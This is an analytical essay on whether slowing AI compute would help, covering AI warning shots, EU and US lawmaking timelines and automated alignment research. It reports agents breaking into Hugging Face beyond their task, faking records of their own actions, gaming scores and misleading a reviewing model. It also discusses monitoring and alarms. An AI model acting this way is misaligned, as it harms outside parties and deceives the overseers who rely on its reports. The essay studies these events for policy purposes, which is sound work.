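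Better alarms could help more than a cap. OpenAI claims that the monitoring it now runs, in which software reads the agents' written reasoning and actions, would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. If they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity under the new rules. A day's notice would then be enough even without a cap. A tenfold slowdown would turn that day into ten, which would help most if staff hesitated or the alarm came late.

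OpenAI made this claim after the event, when it knew what to look for, and nobody has tested the system on a different kind of attack. The decision that followed the alarm was also a weak point in June and early July. The new rule addresses this by making a pause the default, but staff can still wrongly dismiss an alarm as false.

### Whether slower progress brings more warnings

Supporters of slower AI often hope for more warnings and more time to respond to each one. They reason that if the next level of capability takes twice as long to arrive, people will use current systems for twice as long and have more chances to see them go wrong. They also assume that the failures of current systems reveal dangers in later ones, and that people will recognise those failures as warnings and act on them before the next level arrives.

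The starting premise holds only if people use AI as much as before. The number of warnings at one level of capability is roughly

W = r × A × T

where r is the number of warnings per unit of AI work, A is the amount of AI work per month and T is the number of months until the next level. A cap that makes AI ten times slower cuts A to a tenth. If AI's steps took up half the time in AI research, the next level takes at most 5.5 times as long to arrive, as calculated earlier for work done in sequence. W then falls to 55% of its old value. Slower AI produces fewer warnings per level unless AI does all the research, in which case the number stays the same.

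The rate r could fall too. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they worked on a task. If developers stop each run after a fixed number of hours, slower agents would get less done and might never reach the point where they misbehave. That would make the tests safer, but developers would learn less from them.

A limit on training avoids this problem because finished models still run at full speed. If compute and algorithms contribute equally to progress, freezing training compute doubles T and so doubles the number of warnings. A speed limit, if set high, might also slow only the largest systems and leave most use of AI alone. Aguirre's definitions do not add separate conversations together, so millions of people could keep using a model and reporting its failures. Even where warnings become rarer, people have longer to deal with each one. If AI runs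 ten times slower, the average gap between warnings is ten times as long.

More time does not help much if AI systems behave well until they are too capable to stop. A model might also act differently when tested, so that developers learn little from the test. The July agents showed some signs of this. METR found that they extensively researched how to fake the records of their own actions, because they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had reached an answer. About 7% of the records METR evaluated contained successful fakes, all on a small scale.

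These agents' deception attempts were still fairly easy to spot because the agents described them openly in their written reasoning. OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to mislead human reviewers, and the fakes did not affect the logs that OpenAI's monitors use. More capable models may hide their reasoning better, and training against the behaviour seen in July could remove the visible signs without removing the cause. METR wants independent investigators to check whether a developer's fixes address the root causes.

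Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is in ordinary use. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that running models with the instructions and software of its coding product can cut their rate of attacks on outside systems to under 1% of the original. The July attack is therefore good evidence of what the models can do, but weaker evidence of how often customers would see anything similar.

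Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last. If it is, the main value of a slower pace would be the time to act on it.

People may disagree about whether an event was a warning. OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot" to the world (Muncaster, *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a “Warning Shot” to the World*, 2026). Horatau, in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (2026), saw a major failure of ordinary security. He argued that OpenAI had put hostile code in an environment not built for it and had given supposedly isolated agents a shared service with network access. Both descriptions can be true, but they lead to different responses. On Horatau's account, OpenAI needs a better test environment, and there is no particular reason to slow AI down.

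*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* attributes the failure of several earlier warnings to disagreement among experts about what was happening. Its writer took the release of ChatGPT as a warning, but only after having already thought for years about what such an event would mean, and concludes that most of the work happens before the warning. Reactions may also depend on who the attacker is. Bruce Schneier suggests in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that the attack would have been an international crisis if a Chinese company's model had carried it out.

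Some events should be harder to explain away. One reply to *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, a question on LessWrong, proposes a case in which a model clearly subverts security measures and the only good explanation is that it is misaligned and trying to escape. The July attack partly fits this description. The agents defeated security measures at two companies, and METR found that they joined in despite recognising that the attack went beyond their task. But they seem to have been trying to raise their test score, not to escape. People who already worry about AI will see a system that breaks rules to reach its goal, while sceptics can blame a badly designed test that included tasks no agent could solve.

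Even a warning that everyone accepts may lead to little action. Soares (2022), of MIRI, drew this lesson from Covid-19 in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*. The pandemic had killed millions of people, yet governments had not banned research that makes viruses more dangerous. He thought AI would be a harder case. He had some sympathy for the objection that governments respond better when senior advisers press for sensible measures, but doubted that this would change much.

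The events of 2026 count against the strongest form of this pessimism. OpenAI paused some of its training, and governments and companies announced new accords, after an incident that caused limited damage, so companies can evidently change course without a disaster. Soares mainly doubted that governments would do enough, and there is less evidence against that doubt, since none appears to have adopted a compute rate cap. OpenAI's conduct before the breach also fits his view better than its conduct afterwards. It had signs for more than six weeks that its agents were getting around their restrictions, but it shut down the model family most responsible only after another company had been attacked.

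The most practical reply to Soares is to decide in advance what will count as a warning and what people must do in response. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that few people work on this and that ambiguous warnings need the most preparation. If OpenAI's rule on unexplained alarms had been in force on 27 June, staff would have had to pause the test unless they could show within half an hour that the alarm was false. That was two weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face.

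## Time for laws and institutions to adapt

A plan for responding to warnings binds an AI company only if someone has the authority to enforce it. A government has to pass a law to get that authority, and putting the law into effect can take as long as passing it. Companies need technical standards that define compliance. Regulators have to hire staff who understand AI, and auditors have to learn how to inspect it. Officials need powers to demand documents and impose fines, and the first company to face those powers may dispute what the law means. People do nearly all of this work, so a cap on computing would reduce how far AI advances in the meantime without much effect on the work itself.

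### The EU AI Act from proposal to enforcement

The European Union's AI Act has been publicly tested for longer than any other broad AI law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021. The later dates in the table come from European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline it keeps up to date, and The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

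| Date | Step | Months after the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 39 |
| February 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring apply | 45 |
| August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models apply | 51 |
| August 2026 | The Commission can fine those developers | 63 |
| December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems apply | 79 |
| August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products apply | 87 |

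Developers of general-purpose models, which include the large language models behind chatbots, had legal duties for a year before anyone could fine them for a breach. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

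The Commission's AI Office used its new powers within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests for information to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some requests covered security, outside testing and how models are monitored after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

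OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face three weeks before the power to fine began. In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about this and similar incidents, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. It sent more questions on 6 November. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters that companies had filed incident reports, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said the Commission still lacked complete information and had learned of some cases from the press. In early December, Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

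If the proceedings open on that schedule, it will be about six months after the attack but more than five and a half years after the Commission proposed the law. Nearly all of that time went into creating the rules and the powers. A few extra months would therefore help a government with a working regulator far more than one that still has to draft a bill.

### How far AI moves while a law is on its way

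METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete, gives a sense of scale. If a law takes L months and the horizon doubles every d months, then

growth in task length = 2^(L/d)

Suppose the horizon doubles every four months. If a law takes 40 months to enter into force, about as long as the AI Act did, the horizon would double ten times in that period, growing roughly 1,000-fold. AI that could do one-hour tasks when the bill was introduced could do tasks that take a person six months of work when it became law. If a cap halved the pace, the horizon would double five times, growing 32-fold, and the longest tasks AI could do when the bill became law would take a person about four working days.

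The length of tasks AI can complete doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, it grew nearly 50-fold in the 39 months between the AI Act's proposal and its entry into force. A four-month doubling time would bring more change over the same period, but nobody knows how long that pace would last.

Passing the law in half the time has the same effect in this formula as halving the pace of AI. At the full pace, a law that takes 20 months to pass also spans five doublings. Halving both leaves about sixfold growth. US congressional elections are held every two years, however fast AI advances. That is enough time for 64-fold growth at four months per doubling, or eightfold growth at half that pace, so slower progress would give voters more chances to respond to each stage of AI.

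A law on the AI Act's timetable takes 63 months to reach its first fining powers. If a dangerous capability is five years away, those powers would arrive three months too late. By the earlier calculations, a freeze on training compute would add 4.5 years, leaving more than four years for enforcement. If the capability is one year away, the same freeze would add only about 11 months. The total of 23 months is too short for anything like the AI Act, though a shorter law might be ready in time.

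The EU has shown that it can pass AI legislation in less than a year. On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the AI Act. They took effect on 27 July 2026, just over eight months later. But they amended an existing law, and mainly postponed some of its duties.

### Why the EU moved its deadlines

The postponed duties concern high-risk systems. Some stand alone, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit. Others are built into regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. The Omnibus delayed the duties for stand-alone systems by 16 months, from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for systems built into products by a year, to August 2028. It did not postpone the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, which matter more for the dangers that a compute cap is meant to address.

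In the preamble to the European Union's amendments, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lawmakers gave two main reasons for the new dates: technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise companies. The lawmakers concluded that keeping the old date would have raised companies' costs too much.

The standards were late. Under the AI Act, a company that follows an officially recognised standard is legally presumed to comply. According to European Parliament Research, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, in May 2023 to produce standards on high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then an extended one of August 2025. Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, describes exceptional measures in October 2025 to speed up the work, including permission to publish some drafts directly after a successful consultation vote.

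The first standard, on how a company should manage quality, appeared in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it a significant milestone. According to Digital Policy Alert, companies could rely on it for the legal presumption from 14 October, when the EU published a reference to it. The other standards were still in development in October, over three years after the Commission asked for them.

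Governments postponed the deadlines partly because the standards were late, but they also wanted to lower the burden on business. In the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement on the final vote, the member states' governments presented the change as a step towards a more competitive Europe. The late standards made postponement easier to defend, but governments could have kept the deadlines and accepted a rough first year of enforcement.

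### Whether Europe is using the added time

Some of the preparation has gone ahead. Germany has set up its national enforcement system, with the Federal Network Agency as the main supervisor, according to The Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026). The Commission has published a draft template that certain users of high-risk systems will need for assessing effects on people's rights. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the comment period runs to 15 January 2027 and that organisations can volunteer to test the template. The duty to use it begins in December 2027, so there should be time to correct mistakes.

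Other work is behind schedule. Andres Ojaver, an Estonian specialist in data law, said in October 2026 that member states were still setting up their supervisory authorities, according to Report's *Mandatory requirements for high-risk AI systems in EU postponed* (2026). The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on how companies should monitor high-risk systems already in use. If it publishes then, companies will have three months to apply the guidance before the duties begin. A ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026, when the Commission's guidelines on it were still a draft, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

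Europe is using the time, but at a pace that could easily produce another last-minute rush. Lawmakers did reduce the risk of further delay by setting fixed dates in the final law, although they could amend it again. The Commission's original proposal would have let it adjust the dates according to how ready the standards and guidance were. CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* objected that businesses would have no firm date to plan for.

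The sixteen-month postponement gives companies more time to prepare, but it also gives them longer to sell systems that may never have to meet the requirements. A high-risk system that reaches the market before the new date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Separate rules apply to systems meant for public authorities.

The EU gave institutions more time by delaying its rules while AI development continued, whereas a cap would slow AI itself. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows 16-fold during a 16-month delay. If a cap had halved that pace, it would have grown only fourfold.

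### Quicker measures in the United States

Several US states have moved faster than the EU, partly because their laws require less. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists three laws that his company supported: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. He calls them transparency legislation, meaning that developers disclose their safety procedures and test results and report serious incidents. A state can start collecting such reports without first writing detailed technical standards or training inspectors.

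California passed SB 53 in 2025, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, but the audits it requires do not start until 2028. Auditors need that time to learn the work, but in those roughly 18 months the length of tasks AI can complete could grow more than 20-fold if it doubles every four months, or nearly fivefold if it doubles every eight.

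Another California measure, SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have the state's attorney general designate private organisations that could certify AI models as safe enough. Amodei describes a similar "regulatory markets" approach, in which the government authorises and inspects private evaluators. Using private evaluators could spare the state from hiring a large technical staff. But the evaluators would still have to find experts, and if developers could choose who certified their models, they might choose the most lenient evaluator.

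The quickest response was a voluntary White House accord, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The signatories did not have to wait for a legislature, but the accord has no legal force, so any of them can stop complying without breaking the law. Such an accord could be useful for the year or two that a binding law takes, provided that lawmakers do not treat it as a reason to stop working on one.

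Five days earlier, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner had proposed something stricter. Their bill would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce and allow civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, as Mills (2026) reported in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again. Uuk, citing the Financial Times, notes that Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. That may help the bill, but Trump could still veto it.

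### Whether more time makes better law

The history of the AI Act is one good argument for taking time. The 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by the risk of their uses. Parliament and the member states added a chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, 19 months after the proposal. If lawmakers had finished in 18 months, the Act would probably have had no such chapter, and the AI Office would have had little basis for questioning OpenAI in 2026.

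This argument supports a cap less than it first seems to. Lawmakers learned from new AI products. A cap that delayed those products would have delayed that learning too, and the Act might have passed before anyone in parliament had used a chatbot. A cap helps more with work that mainly needs time, such as studying existing models, consulting the people affected and recruiting experts. The Act's Advisory Forum, which brings in outside views, held only its second meeting in November 2026, more than two years after the Act entered into force. At that meeting, its members elected their chairs and adopted rules of procedure. More time before the next jump in AI capability would help a body like that become useful.

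However, time without a deadline may be wasted. The Omnibus shows how much a deadline can help. According to Mondaq, negotiators had expected to agree in late April 2026 but were still arguing over which product laws to cover. The original high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August, which put pressure on them to finish. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records that Parliament approved the text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The law took effect six days before the deadline.

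The standards bodies also had deadlines and missed two of them. The difference may be who would have suffered from a delay. Without the Omnibus, thousands of companies would have faced duties they did not know how to meet, and they could complain to their governments. When the standards were late, the EU postponed the duties. If governments expect a cap to last until they are ready, they may behave like the standards bodies. A cap that expired on a fixed date would put more pressure on them, but it might end before the work was done.

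Caps would also give lobbyists more time. Peter Barnett of MIRI expects AI companies to gain political and economic power and use it to oppose restrictions. In *The Closing Window* (2026), he adds that their leaders tend to believe in the benefits of advanced AI and stand to gain personally from building it. But companies don't all lobby in the same direction. Anthropic is promising substantial financial backing for its proposals, which include mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models and a government power to block their release. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in such rules, since they would apply to its competitors and could be harder for smaller ones to meet.

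Campaigners for stricter rules can also use the time. Uuk describes an open letter in which several civil society groups, researchers and members of the European Parliament ask the EU for full enforcement. They point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers report about themselves, and they want regulators to be able to verify claims about compute use and test results. Regulators would need the same ability to enforce a compute rate cap. More time probably favours whichever side can keep paying people to work on the issue, which will usually be the companies.

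### The Collingridge dilemma

Lawmakers who act early also risk writing rules that fit badly. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described the problem in 1980. While a technology is new, governments can easily change how it develops, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, businesses and the public depend on the technology and changing it is expensive.

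Amodei uses this dilemma to explain why Anthropic at first backed only transparency laws. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, it was unclear what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so detailed rules might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Developers' reports would provide evidence for better rules later. He now considers the risks clear enough for binding regulation, and he worries that governments' early steps are at least a year behind. At a doubling every four months, the length of tasks AI can complete grows eightfold in a year.

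In the summer's incidents, agents attacked other companies during internal testing, before any customer was using them in that way. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers this. Bloomberg notes that the Act has exemptions for research, but sources told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. A law drafted after July 2026 would presumably have addressed such cases directly.

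A cap would ease the dilemma if people learned about AI's effects faster than they came to depend on it. Whether they would is uncertain and depends on the kind of cap. A cap on training alone would give regulators more time to study existing models before stronger ones arrive. It would also give businesses more time to build the existing models into their work, and they may then resist any limit on using them. A cap on inference low enough to reduce everyday use would slow this dependence, but it would also give people less experience to learn from.

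Governments can partly avoid the choice by creating powers before they know exactly how they will use them. A law could require incident reports now and authorise a regulator to impose specific limits later, when the evidence supports them. The regulator could then respond in weeks or months, as the AI Office did in August 2026. But legislators would be giving officials broad power over an industry while keeping less say in how that power is used. Amodei wants any power to block models limited to four named risks, with protections against political favouritism.

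### What governments could lose while they wait

*The Closing Window*, which MIRI published in August 2026, asks whether governments could still restrain AI if they later decided they had to. Barnett considers a plan much like MIRI's draft treaty, identifies 15 developments that could make the plan unworkable, and judges how hard each would be to undo.

| Difficulty of undoing it | Developments |
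|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better algorithms; new approaches to AI that need less compute; the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model; the release of such a model; the release of AI that can survive and copy itself without human help |
| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; training spread across many small sites; failure of limits on research; society's dependence on AI; a less favourable balance between major powers |
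| Reversible | Ways to fool chip monitoring; company influence; states' refusal to accept inspections; weak enforcement |

Creating a dangerous model matters so much because running a model takes far less hardware than training it. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a single cluster of a few chips can then run it. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Developers make many copies during training, and nobody has a reliable way to prove to a rival country that every copy has been deleted. Once a dangerous model exists, a limit on training would come too late, and inspectors would have to watch even small groups of chips.

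Barnett also warns that governments might not notice when they had waited too long. No one knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or how to tell in advance whether a model could automate AI research well enough to produce a dangerous successor. He therefore recommends acting before the evidence is clear. This is reasonable if mistakes are irreversible, but governments would then be acting when they knew least, which is the other half of Collingridge's problem. The table is also one researcher's judgement, and MIRI already favours halting the development of superintelligence.

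A compute cap would postpone dangerous models and might slow the search for better algorithms. But smugglers could keep moving chips, companies could keep selling them to small buyers, and researchers could keep improving ways to train a model across many sites. A cap might even give them more reason to. A government that only waited during the cap would be in a worse position on these problems than when the cap began.

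Because of this uncertainty, Barnett recommends starting with measures that keep later choices open and cost relatively little now. He wants governments to find out where AI chips are, require new chips to report their location, keep chip production concentrated in a few places, and fund research on monitoring. Developers would have to report their models' capabilities, their stocks of chips and any incidents. He also recommends that the United States and China begin sharing information, such as the locations of their large data centres.

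Some of these steps would have bigger drawbacks than he suggests. His proposed limit on direct chip sales to small buyers would push universities and start-ups towards renting computing from a few large companies. Most of the steps would still be useful under several policies, including a compute rate cap, which no government could enforce without knowing where the chips are. Preparing now would also save part of the time that a cap is meant to provide, since a cap that starts sooner adds a longer delay.

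## Time for alignment research to mature

Developers can comply with a government requirement to make their models safe only if someone knows how. Supporters of caps hope that researchers would use the added time to find out. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* starts from the point that safety progress takes time. He argues that people fail if they don't have enough time at each stage to make the next stage's models safe. Carlsmith works at Anthropic, but the essay gives his own views.

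For a cap to help in this way, four things have to be true:

1. The cap slows the growth of AI capability.
2. Alignment research keeps its pace under the cap.
3. What researchers learn from today's models still holds for later, stronger ones.
4. Developers adopt the results.

If a capability is five years away, a freeze on training compute would delay it by 2 to 12 years, according to the earlier estimates. A limit on computing speed slows capability progress mainly once AI systems do much of the research. By then, AI may also be doing much of the alignment research, and the limit could slow that too.

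### What alignment research needs

| What the research uses | Effect of a cap on computing speed | Effect of a cap on training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Human thought, one step after another | None | None |
| More people working side by side | None | None |
| Compute for experiments | Slows only experiments that would run above the limit | Rules out experiments that train very large models |
| AI assistants | Slows them if the limit is low enough to reach ordinary agents | Delays better assistants |
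| Access to strong models | May slow existing models, and delays new ones if AI helps to build them | Delays new models |

If people do most of the alignment research, it should keep nearly all of its pace under either cap. But Carlsmith calls human researchers "too scarce and slow", and therefore puts great weight on having AI do the work. He adds that time would still matter if AI did all of it, because AI researchers need time too. He also warns that the strictest forms of restraint, which shut down nearly all AI development, can leave no room for the alignment research they are meant to make time for.

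### When a cap slows both kinds of research

Suppose a dangerous model is 24 months away, and making it safe would take 30 months of alignment work. Without a cap, researchers would finish 80% of that work before the model arrived. Now suppose a cap halves the speed of AI, and AI's steps account for half the time that capability research takes. If those steps must happen in sequence, the model arrives after 24 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 2) = 36 months. How much this helps depends on the share of the alignment work that AI does.

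| Case | Model arrives after | Alignment work takes | Finished when the model arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 24 months | 30 months | 80% |
| Cap, with AI taking half the time in alignment work | 36 months | 45 months | 80% |
| Cap, with AI taking nine tenths of the time | 36 months | 57 months | 63% |
| Cap, with AI taking a tenth of the time | 36 months | 33 months | All, with 3 months to spare |
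| Cap that exempts alignment work | 36 months | 30 months | All, with 6 months to spare |

If AI takes up the same share of both kinds of research, the extra year may help legislators, but alignment researchers are no further ahead when the model arrives. In general, if AI's steps take a share g of the time in capability research and a share f in alignment research, and a cap makes AI s times slower, then

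alignment work finished on arrival changes by a factor of (1 − g + g × s) / (1 − f + f × s)

The factor is above 1 only if g is larger than f. A cap on AI's speed therefore helps alignment research if capability research depends more on AI, and harms it if alignment research depends more on AI. Exempting alignment work from the cap sets the denominator to 1, so alignment research gains the whole delay.

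### Research that has to happen in sequence

The table treats alignment work as one job with a known length. Soares thinks the length depends on how much of the work people can do in parallel. In *A note about differential technological development*, he imagines that aligning a system as capable as a human would take 1,000 person-years. Researchers could do 900 of these in parallel, in five-year pieces, so a large enough group might finish them in five years. The other 100 make up four projects that each take 25 years, however many people join, because their steps must happen in order.

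In this example, the work takes at least 25 years. If human-level AI is 26 years away, an advance that brings it two years closer is fatal, even if it also completes all 900 years of parallel work. A cap that added two years to a 24-year wait would leave just enough time.

Most people who now worry about AI expect to have far less than 24 years. In the earlier example, even a freeze on compute combined with restrictions that halve algorithmic progress would stretch a five-year wait to only 19 years. At the same growth rates, freezing compute alone would leave 25 years only if the capability were about 13 years away without the freeze. Someone who accepts Soares's picture should want a halt lasting decades, which a cap could at best begin.

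His figures are an illustration, not an estimate. He thinks a large group could observe an AI system's behavior in parallel, but that finding the right concepts for thinking about minds is mostly sequential. In the worst case, he writes, a field may need a new generation of researchers who grew up with a half-finished theory and are young enough to replace it. He sees this pattern in the history of mathematics and quantum physics. Still, he doesn't want everyone to switch to theoretical work, because he is too pessimistic about it.

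One commenter on the post objected that Soares drew his examples from mathematics and theory, which are unusually sequential, whereas engineering can go much faster with more people, as it has in wartime. Another replied that engineers can divide up the work only after someone has worked out what to build, and that alignment has not reached that stage. A third suggested that a complete theory may be unnecessary. If rough methods are good enough for the current generation of AI, that generation can help align the next, provided the methods stay ahead of capability. A cap would help by lengthening the time between generations, so even a delay of a year or two could be worthwhile.

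AI might also shorten the sequential work by thinking faster than people. The minimum wait between computations that Aguirre suggested would remove that advantage, though more copies could still be run. Capability research has sequential steps too. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* considers how these steps could slow the growth that automated research might bring, or keep it from becoming explosive. It also points out that AI systems could speed up research by developing better judgement about what to try, as well as by running more copies.

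### Anthropic's automated researchers

Some of the best evidence on how much alignment research AI can do comes from an experiment at Anthropic. Chen, Wen and Kirchner built research agents from the company's model Claude Opus 4.8 and asked them to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small, openly available models. They first reported the experiment in August 2026 in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which they later gave the more cautious title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

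| Alignment failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request that someone has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Follows an instruction hidden in the material it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or secret actions to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | States something it internally represents as false when under pressure |
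| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape its answer |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the other agents' results and a survey of published methods, chose a training method and wrote a short paper describing it. Another AI model checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using the test questions or copying a stronger model's answers. The agent then trained the small model for about half an hour on one Nvidia H200 chip, and a separate program scored the result.

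The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method had closed. The program combined three to five tests by taking their geometric mean, so a method that left any of them unimproved scored zero. It also rejected methods that clearly made the model worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions. The researchers hid one further test from the agents to check whether the improvements were general. The agents' top-scoring method beat the untrained model on this hidden test for all ten failures. The method picked for wider testing also did better on almost every failure in Petri, an automated audit that uses simulated conversations to bring out a model's bad behaviour.

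Twenty-eight people with at least a year of experience in AI safety (2.5 years on average) had up to eight hours each, and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents' best method closed more of the gap than the best human idea, and the agents overtook the human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the people 20%, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. Giving agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

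The contest was uneven, and Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct comparison. The people could not test their ideas and try again, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well partly by luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the capability checks. Researchers at leading AI companies, with more time and more at stake, might also have done better. The contest is good evidence that agents can search through many methods cheaply, at about $4 an hour per agent, but weak evidence that they have better ideas than people.

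The agents also relied heavily on what people had already published. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on a technique from 2023. Without the survey of published work, the score on sycophancy fell from about 29% to 21%, although the researchers ran this comparison only once. Nothing in the experiment suggests the agents could supply the new concepts Soares thinks are missing.

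The tests cover only failures that researchers already know how to measure. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith is likewise most optimistic about research that people can check with experiments or formal proofs. He hopes that AI could do a huge amount of this work and that this would make it safer to automate conceptual research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains that conceptual research may go wrong because much of alignment research consists of judgements that people cannot easily check. Training AI to win human approval therefore does not ensure that its conclusions are correct. Systematic errors could go unnoticed in single results or in an argument for a model's safety that combines many of them. Developers might then release a dangerous model, believing that the research was finished.

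Some of the agents cheated even on these measurable tasks. Chen and colleagues caught 39 cases among 1,601 methods. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance, and in eight it tried to mislead the model reviewing its proposal. No cheating attempt became a reported result. The researchers expect that an agent more determined to raise its score could be harder to catch.

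### What a limit on inference would do to such research

Aguirre's and Miotti's caps would not have slowed this experiment. An H200 is about as fast as an H100, so the five chips training the small models ran at no more than about 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s. On the same assumptions as the earlier estimate for the Hugging Face attack, the agents probably used far less. The total is about 1/2,000 of Miotti's limit and 1/20,000 of Aguirre's.

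A cap low enough to slow single agents would lengthen the search. With five agents trying about 150 methods in 48 hours, each agent finishes one about every 1.6 hours, including half an hour of training. If the cap made the agents ten times slower but did not slow the training runs, the other 1.1 hours would become 11, and the search would take about two weeks instead of two days. The agents would overtake the best human idea after about two days instead of 6.4 hours. Two weeks is still quick for failures like these, but the same slowdown would matter much more for a research programme that needed a hundred such searches, each building on the last.

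An exemption could protect this work, but inspectors would find it hard to police. A company could use the same agents, replace the safety tests with capability tests and change almost nothing else. Inspectors would have to see what the agents were trying to improve, not just how much computing they used. It would be simpler to set the cap high enough that small experiments never reach it, though this would also leave small capability experiments unrestricted.

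It is uncertain whether alignment or capability research depends more on AI. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asks whether AI can help alignment researchers as much as it already helps those building the next models. Chen and colleagues worry that it may not. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to train and could be tested quickly. Harder failures may appear only after an AI system has worked on something for days, and researchers may need many such runs to see them reliably. If alignment research relies less on AI for this reason, slowing AI would help it catch up with capability research.

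Slower agents would also be easier to supervise. Chen and colleagues note that the agents produce far more methods than a person could inspect by rerunning them. If the agents ran at a tenth of the speed, the same reviewers could inspect ten times as large a share of the methods. More review would help less with the problems Bowkis and colleagues describe, in which even a careful reviewer may approve a wrong conclusion.

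### Whether the results hold for stronger models

Some researchers doubt that people can learn much about dangerous AI before they have something close to it. In the discussion of Soares's post, one commenter guessed that many people at Anthropic hold a mild version of this view. As an example, the commenter said that people can mostly understand what the parts of a deep network trained on a large collection of photographs do, but not the parts of a simpler network trained only to read handwritten digits. On this view, a cap that kept researchers on weak models would give them more time but little to learn from. Soares thinks the stronger claim, that alignment has to wait for human-level AI, is harmful because it encourages safety-minded people to help build such AI sooner.

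Chen and colleagues' results give some support to those who want to start now. Methods that the agents developed on small models also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. If developers increase the training data in proportion, training a model of that size takes about 22 times the compute, or roughly two years of growth at the recent rate of fivefold a year. But these methods fix behaviour that the small models already showed. Some failures may be too rare or too mild in weak models for anyone to have built a test for them, and then become dangerous in stronger ones. The researchers also did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

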